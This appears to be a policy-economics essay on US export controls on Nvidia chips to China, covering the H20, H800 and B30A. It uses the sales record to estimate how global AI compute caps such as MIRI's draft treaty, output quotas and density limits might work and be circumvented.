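| Taken 25% of Nvidia's actual computing revenue | $25.6 billion | 52% | 18% |
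| Taken 19% of Nvidia's actual computing revenue | $19.4 billion | 68% | 24% |
| Grown as fast as customers outside the US and China | $15.6 billion | 85% | 30% |
| Not grown after October 2023 | $14.5 billion | 92% | 32% |

The last row is hard to believe in the middle of an AI boom, especially as Chinese companies had been buying as many chips as Nvidia would deliver. The extra chips in the top row are also unlikely, because packaging capacity was short in 2024. A reasonable central estimate is that half to two-thirds of spending was retained, but 85% is possible if the boom was mainly American.

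Compute retention is much less sensitive to this choice. A dollar spent on H20s bought only 35% as much computing speed, so buyers would have lost about two-thirds of their computing power even if they had spent as much as they would have without the limit. To avoid any loss, they would have had to spend almost three times that amount.

### Why the record doesn't give an elasticity of substitution

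Economists measure how easily buyers swap one product for another with the elasticity of substitution. For a permitted chip and a barred one, it would be:

Elasticity of substitution = % change in (permitted chips bought ÷ barred chips bought) ÷ % change in (price of barred chip ÷ price of permitted chip)

Suppose the H100 becomes 10% more expensive relative to the H20, and companies respond by buying 30% more H20s for every H100. The elasticity is then 3. A value near zero would mean that buyers hardly respond to relative prices, and a very high value that they treat the two chips as almost interchangeable.

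Estimating this number requires sales of both chips at two or more relative prices. The Chinese purchases don't provide them, because the US government barred the better chip instead of making it more expensive. Nvidia (2025) told investors that it had received no licences to ship China the chips restricted in 2023. Legal sales of the H100 there were zero, so the number of H20s bought per H100 is undefined, and there was no legal H100 price from which to calculate a relative price.

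Two companies could both prefer the H100, yet one would switch to the H20 if the H100's price rose by 10%, while the other would switch only if it tripled. When Washington bars the H100, both may buy the same number of H20s, and nobody could tell from Nvidia's sales that their elasticities are very different.

Treating the ban as a very high price doesn't solve the problem, because the formula requires a specific price. Smugglers sold barred chips in China at a premium, but their buyers also took on legal risk and gave up warranties, and estimates of the quantities are very uncertain. Outside China, companies could choose freely between the H20 and stronger chips, but the only known sale of H20s there was at an undisclosed price. The 25% tariff on the H200 might have provided a useful price change if Beijing had let companies buy as many as they wanted.

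What the 2024 figures can give, roughly, is the price elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much less computing people buy when it becomes more expensive. If buyers cared only about computing speed, the limit raised the price of each unit to 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.9 times its earlier level. For a change this large, the calculation uses natural logarithms (ln) instead of simple percentages:

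ln(0.24) ÷ ln(0.35) = 1.4

ln(0.18) ÷ ln(0.35) = 1.6

At these values, a 1% rise in the price of computing reduces purchases by about 1.5%. With spending retention of 85%, the elasticity would be about 1.1. All these figures are probably too high for Chinese demand as a whole, because they count a company that moved to Huawei or smuggled chips as having given up computing. They also leave out the H20's cheap memory bandwidth, which was why many companies wanted it.

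### The B30A, a weaker chip with little loss per dollar

The B30A, a chip that Nvidia proposed for China in 2025, shows how much computing per dollar matters. Adamson and colleagues analysed it using press reports of its design. It would have had one piece of processing silicon and four stacks of memory, half as many of each as Nvidia's leading B300. This would have given it half the B300's computing speed and memory bandwidth at about half the price.

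| | Computing speed | Price per chip | Computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 compared with H100, 2024 | 15% | 43% | 35% |
| B30A compared with B300, reported | 50% | 42% | 118% |

The two weaker chips, the H20 and the B30A, each cost a little over 40% as much as the stronger one. The H20 was a bad deal for computing because Nvidia had disabled most of a large, expensive chip to meet the 2023 limits, while the B30A would have been a good deal because Nvidia would have used half as many parts.

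The 118% figure is too favourable, since chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. To match a given number of B300s, a company would need twice as many B30As, along with more servers and more networking. Adamson and colleagues estimate that equal performance would require 1.1 times the spending on servers, twice the spending on networking and 0.8 times the spending on energy. They weight these by each item's share of the cost of a B300 cluster:

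(71% × 1.1) + (19% × 2) + (10% × 0.8) = 124%

A company using B30As would therefore pay 24% more for the same computing power, or get about 19% less for the same money. The estimate is rough because no B30A servers were on sale, so Adamson and colleagues assumed that the ratio of server price to chip price would match the H20's. But even a large error would leave the loss far smaller than the H20's 65%.

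The B30A's total processing performance would have been about 30,000, more than 18 times the 1,600 threshold for chips of its density, so Nvidia could not have sold it without a change in American policy. The US government approved the older H200 instead. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the proposed B30A. But the launch prices that Del Sozzo and colleagues used imply that the H200 gives only 39% as much computing speed per dollar as the B300.

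A per-chip ceiling can therefore halve the speed of the best permitted chip and still cost buyers very little. Buyers lose much more when the seller can't reduce its costs in line with the chip's performance, as with the H20.

### Buyers adapted, and most still got less

People who think the limits fail usually point to how well Chinese companies adapted. Kumar (2025) argued in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that export controls had only pushed China to build its own AI hardware. *Whack-a-Chip* made a similar argument about software, which lets developers do more with weak chips. According to Zafar's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had conceded the Chinese market to local companies and that Huawei was doing well.

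The figures for the A800 and H800 fit this view best. Buyers kept at least 80% of their spending and lost hardly any peak computing speed, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on the H800 despite its slower links between chips. The H20's memory bandwidth also supports this view, because buyers who mainly wanted to generate text could still get a cheap and capable chip under the 2023 rule.

Huang's statement is weaker evidence because it concerns Nvidia's sales, and a Chinese company that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's can still end up with less computing power. CFR cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100. Huawei also can't make enough chips to make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei could be producing only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia by 2028.

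The case that limits work starts from how much computing power the buyers ended up with. In 2024 they kept about a fifth through the H20. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Smuggling probably makes the true share higher. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total computing power, so if the 5% excludes them, counting them would raise the share to about 7.5%. That would still be small for a country that once supplied up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

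IFP's projections are consistent with this. Adamson and colleagues calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and stopped smuggling, but only about four times as much if it allowed B30A exports and China bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output. IFP separately estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. These are scenarios based on the assumption that Chinese companies would buy very large quantities if they could. The orders for 2 million H200s make that plausible, although buyers had probably inflated them.

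The evidence on training under the 2023 limits favours the view that export limits work. Chinese companies adapted, but their money bought about a third as much computing speed, and they spent less of it on Nvidia's permitted chips. The 2022 limits had much less effect because Nvidia could comply without making computing more expensive.

If the other routes (domestic chips, smuggling and foreign data centres) made up most of the shortfall, as they do in the invented example for 2024, the loss for China as a whole was much smaller than the H20 figures suggest. Kumar's argument concerns a longer period than these purchases cover, but Huawei's reliance on foreign silicon and memory is a reason to doubt that China could soon replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

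## What the record predicts for a global cap

Chinese companies could rent or smuggle banned chips because the American limits did not apply to most other buyers. Several researchers have proposed global caps, mainly because they fear that much more powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. How useful the Chinese purchases are as a guide depends on what such a cap would limit.

### What the proposals would limit

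Andrea Miotti and a collaborator drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023. Its main provision bans developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computing. This limits each training run, but not how powerful a chip can be or how many chips companies can make or buy.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries would agree not to export the most advanced AI chips, at least in large quantities, to any country that does not comply with an international agency's safeguards. This would put a per-chip ceiling on non-compliant countries, much like the one China faced.

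*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an output quota. Governments would give their chipmakers shares of a worldwide limit on high-performance chips and adjust the limit over time, as OPEC does with oil. They would define "high-performance" by computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results. Chips below that threshold wouldn't count toward the quota. For a buyer who couldn't get a counted chip, the quota would work like a per-chip ceiling, because the buyer could still purchase weaker chips without limit.

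The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine several limits:

- Governments would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the draft's figure for DeepSeek-V3.
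- Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.
- A council, initially just the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.
- Governments would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips.

The third measure is an optional output quota. The research restriction would gradually come to resemble a per-chip ceiling at about the level of the best chips that existed when the restriction began.

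The global version of the rule China faced would bar everyone from buying chips above a stated speed. None of these proposals takes that form, but governments might choose it because they already have American rules to copy.

### What should happen again under a per-chip ceiling

Nvidia responded to both American thresholds by designing chips that narrowly complied, and chipmakers would have even more reason to do this if a global cap covered all their customers. They could also improve any feature the cap didn't limit. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best designs that the American limits allowed. The optimised designs were 27% faster than a restricted chip at generating text and 4% faster at reading prompts. These designs existed only as models, but Nvidia had already shown with the H20 that the approach worked.

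A limit on clusters would probably have a similar effect. Under MIRI's draft, owners would have a reason to build clusters just below 16 H100-equivalents and then try to train one model across several of them. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a job. Separate sites could stay below that speed, and inspectors might struggle to detect that they were working together. That speed is a sixteenth of what one common network card carries, so training across sites would be much harder to engineer than DeepSeek's work on the H800. Scher and colleagues foresaw the problem, and their draft restricts research on this kind of training.

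Buyers would also pay more for each unit of computing. The increase would depend on whether makers could cut their costs along with the chip's speed, as Nvidia could have with the B30A but not with the H20. Nvidia sold the H20 in China at about half the H100's price, partly because Huawei was competing for the same customers. A ceiling that also covered Huawei would remove that pressure on prices.

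Buyers would rush to order before the deadline, as they did in early 2025, when IFP counted more than 1.3 million H20s awaiting export to China. Those Chinese buyers could hope to receive chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold elsewhere, but in a global rush there would be no other market to draw on. If every buyer wanted a year's supply within 120 days, factories working at their normal rate could make only a third of it. The rush would therefore raise prices and change who got the chips more than it would increase production.

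Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a global ban could stockpile chips too, to keep AI capacity that nobody monitors. Chipmakers could also stockpile parts, as Huawei did with foreign memory.

Buyers would shift to chips that are strong in whatever the rule did not measure. Applying the 2023 thresholds worldwide would leave memory bandwidth unrestricted, so companies that mainly generate text in small batches would lose little, while companies that train large models would lose much more.

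### What the same factories could make

Chinese buyers partly made up for the H20's low speed by buying more chips. Nvidia could supply them because most of its customers were not subject to the limit. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed for China made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal. These chips used a larger share of the silicon because the H20 was cheap for its size. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s and, by October 2025, 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, so H20s were about 27% of the total for these three chips.

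Factory capacity was already a concern when the United States allowed sales of the H200. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) made licences depend partly on how the sales would affect global supply. A global cap would make factory capacity a much more important constraint, because every buyer would want extra chips to make up for the lost speed.

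The H100 and H200 each contain one piece of processing silicon of the same design, according to IFP, and the H20 is a cut-down version of it. A factory would therefore give up roughly one H100 for every H20 it made. If the factories that made those 4 million Hopper chips had made only H20s:

4 million × 0.15 = 600,000 H100-equivalents

A world that could buy only H20s would have lost about 85% of its new computing power for training. Total memory bandwidth would have risen by 19% if all the chips replaced had been H100s. The number of H20s made might have been slightly higher than the number of chips they replaced, because some chips with too many defects to be H100s could still work as H20s. It could also have been lower if memory were scarce, since an H20 has 20% more memory than an H100.

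Makers could respond by designing smaller chips and fitting more on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which factories cut chips. An H100 has a performance density of 19.4 (15,800 ÷ 814). At that density, a chip as fast as the H20 would need only about 122 square millimetres, so makers could cut six or seven from the silicon used for one H100. If the ceiling limited only the speed of each chip, the world could recover nearly all its lost computing this way.

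Officials added the density limit in 2023 to prevent this, as The National Law Review reports. A density limit fixes how much computing a maker can get from each square millimetre, whatever the size of the chip. At the 2023 limit of 3.2:

3.2 ÷ 19.4 = 16.5% of the H100's computing from the same silicon

The 2023 rule applies its density test only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. A chip with the H100's density and an area of about 82 square millimetres would fall just under that threshold. Almost ten such chips would fit in the area of one H100, and together they would match its speed. A global cap that copied the 2023 rule unchanged would therefore not prevent the switch to smaller chips.

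Memory would be the next obstacle. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so replacing it with ten small chips that use one stack each would take twice as many. If memory makers could not increase their output, the 20 million stacks in 4 million H100s would supply only 20 million small chips, which together would have about half the computing speed of the H100s.

| What the factories for 4 million H100s make instead | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
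|---|---|---|
| H20s | 4 million | 600,000 |
| Chips of any size, all under a density limit of 3.2 | varies | 660,000 |
| Small chips just under a TPP of 1,600, with the same memory supply | 20 million | 2.0 million |
| The same small chips, with enough memory for all | about 40 million | almost 4 million |

The last two rows are optimistic because buyers would need five to ten times as many chips, with more servers and links between them. Even doubling the number of chips would have raised the cost of a B30A cluster by about a quarter. The designs would also take time. The H20 took almost six months to become widely available in China, even though Nvidia was reusing existing silicon.

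A density limit that covered every chip would keep computing power low for longer, but not forever. Chips under the limit do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so older factories could start making them, and companies could also build new factories. The estimate of about 15% therefore applies only to the first year or two, before chipmakers can adjust.

### Output quotas and the lesson from Japanese cars

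The Chinese purchases provide little evidence about an output quota, because the limits on the A800, H800 and original H20 did not restrict total quantity. Economists have better evidence from import quotas on other goods.

In April 1981 Japan began limiting the number of cars it exported to the United States. In the years that followed, many Japanese models became heavier and more powerful and gained features such as air conditioning, according to Feenstra in *Product variety, trade, and growth*. The limit gave manufacturers a reason to upgrade because it capped the number of cars, regardless of their value.

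Suppose a maker sells a basic car for $5,000 and a better one for $10,000, and scarcity adds $1,000 to the price of each. The basic car becomes 20% more expensive and the better one only 10%, so the better one is now a relatively good deal. A 25% tariff would raise both prices by the same proportion and leave the choice between them unchanged.

American trade policy provided a test of this reasoning. Japanese cars were under a quota, but Japanese compact trucks instead faced a 25% tariff from August 1980. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) compared the two from 1979 to 1985 and found that the cars improved substantially, while the change in the trucks was ambiguous. Feenstra estimated the quota's welfare cost (the loss to the economy) at more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984.

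The European evidence is weaker. *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* finds that Japanese cars sold in France and Germany also improved between 1981 and 1983. But the French limit seems to have become strictly binding only around 1984, and the German one not before 1985, so the limits may not have caused those improvements.

A quota on the number of AI chips should have the same effect as the American car quota. If scarcity added $5,000 to the price of every chip, an H20 at $12,200 would become 41% more expensive and an H200 at $28,200 only 18%. Makers would therefore concentrate on their fastest chips. Measured by TPP, a quota of 4 million chips would allow 600,000 H100-equivalents if makers filled it with H20s and about 15 million if they filled it with B300s. Makers could also put more pieces of silicon in each chip, as Nvidia did with Blackwell.

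MIRI's draft would partly prevent this by restricting better chip designs, though makers could still switch to the fastest designs that already existed.

Upgrading can waste money when buyers don't fully value the extra features. Feenstra's *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* argues that American car buyers valued the added features at less than their earlier market value, resulting in a loss of between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading. The loss might be smaller for chips because several customers can share a fast chip through a cloud company.

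If the quota counted total computing power instead, a faster chip would use up more of the quota and this incentive would disappear. Makers would then compete on features the quota didn't count, such as memory, links between chips and energy use. Buyers would also look for hardware the quota didn't cover. In Russia, where sanctions restrict chip imports, the most popular model in the AI accelerator market in 2025 was the RTX 4060, an Nvidia gaming card, according to the Russian analysts TAdviser, cited in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. China's orders for millions of workstation cards suggest the same pattern.

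Buyers could also keep old chips running for longer and use better software. Barnett cites estimates that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a fixed quota on computing would allow steadily more capable models.

Scarcity would raise prices as well. If buyers respond to the price of computing in a regular way:

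Price increase = (1 ÷ share of computing left)^(1 ÷ price elasticity of demand)

The H20 sales in 2024 implied a price elasticity of roughly 1.5, or 1.1 if Chinese demand would have grown more slowly without the limits. A quota that halved the supply of computing would then raise its price by 60% to 90% and reduce sellers' total revenue by 6% to 20%.

Those estimates are based on buyers who could turn to Huawei or to smugglers. A global quota would leave fewer alternatives, so demand would probably respond less to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the supply would make computing four times as expensive and double sellers' revenue. Chipmakers given free quotas could therefore profit from a cap, but governments could collect much of the extra money by auctioning the quotas instead.

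### Which outlets would close

A global cap would greatly reduce two of the routes Chinese companies used. They could no longer avoid the limit by renting chips abroad if foreign data centres couldn't buy faster chips either. Smugglers would have no new supply of barred chips unless a factory made them illegally. The third route, buying domestic chips, would close only if the cap also applied to Chinese chipmakers.

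If a cap applied only to new sales, existing chips would become more valuable, and their owners could rent them out or resell them. Scher and colleagues note that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so this supply would shrink. Until then, the world could have far more computing power than the estimates for new production imply.

A country outside the agreement could undermine it in one of two ways, depending on whether it made chips. A country without chip factories would have to buy chips from members or smuggle them. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, but its companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Russia's experience suggests that some chips would get through such a ban. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia chips reach Russia at a premium through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and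 India, and customers there are increasingly considering Chinese cards. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure could manage a few such countries, unless they had gathered enough chips for a large training run.

A country with its own chipmakers, most obviously China, would be a much bigger problem. Huawei is expected to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But if a global cap with a density limit cut Nvidia's output to about 16% of its former computing power, and China did not take part, Huawei's output would be about a quarter of Nvidia's. Its 910C chips would also be about five times as fast as an H20, so buyers everywhere would have a reason to switch.

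This would be a more extreme version of a concern about the AI Diffusion Framework, an American plan to limit chip exports to many countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the plan could push those countries towards alternative AI technology led by China. Members of a global agreement could limit that shift by withholding memory and manufacturing equipment. Losing foreign memory alone would cut Huawei's expected 2026 output by more than 40%. Even so, a worldwide per-chip ceiling would make little sense without China, and MIRI's draft makes China a founding member of the council.

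### What to count and when to start

Counting total computing power works better than counting chips, since it removes the incentive to make each chip faster. Governments could add up the speed of the chips that factories produce. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring production feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. But a limit on production would also restrict harmless uses, such as running existing models.

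Measuring how much computing people use would allow more precise limits, but the technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that meters built into chips still needed basic development. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years for enough chips to have them.

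Inspectors would also have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their own threshold of 16 chips is well below that. A higher threshold would be easier to enforce but would leave more computing unmonitored.

Measuring several properties of a chip would close the gap that the H20 used. Ning and Wentzlaff found that combining speed with other design features predicted a chip's performance much more precisely than speed alone, with a spread up to 42 times narrower. The United States has since moved in this direction with the BIS (2026) rule that opened case-by-case licensing for the H200, which requires a chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is about a quarter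 below both limits, so chipmakers could still design a chip about a third better on each measure.

MIRI's cluster limit shows how much a second measure can matter. If the limit counted only computing speed, an owner could keep 106 H20s without monitoring, with eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. But the draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which reduces the number to 13 H20s, with slightly less bandwidth than the 16 H100s. The draft doesn't limit memory bandwidth itself, so a maker could still sell chips with a small amount of very fast memory.

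Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit based on computing operations, because measures of memory and links are more complex and vary more between systems. This is reasonable for a rule aimed only at training. If governments also wanted to limit the running of finished models, the H20 sales show that such a rule would miss chips suited to that work. Adding measures of memory and links would also catch more ordinary products, such as gaming cards. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest that rules could allow gaming chips whose design makes them poor at AI.

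Short notice would leave companies less time to stockpile. The sudden American licence requirement of April 2025 kept most of the H20s on order out of China, but it also cost Nvidia $4.5 billion, and a sudden worldwide rule would impose such losses on many companies at once. A global cap would also be harder to impose by surprise, because countries usually negotiate treaties for months or years and companies would see the limit coming. Once the agreement in MIRI's draft was in force, however, the head of its technical body could tighten the training and cluster limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency.

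A cap that covered existing chips would do more to discourage stockpiling, because chips bought early would still fall under the rules. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to declare their clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest data centres and adding smaller ones in stages, which would give inspectors time to prepare. They acknowledge that this would also give governments more opportunity to hide chips.
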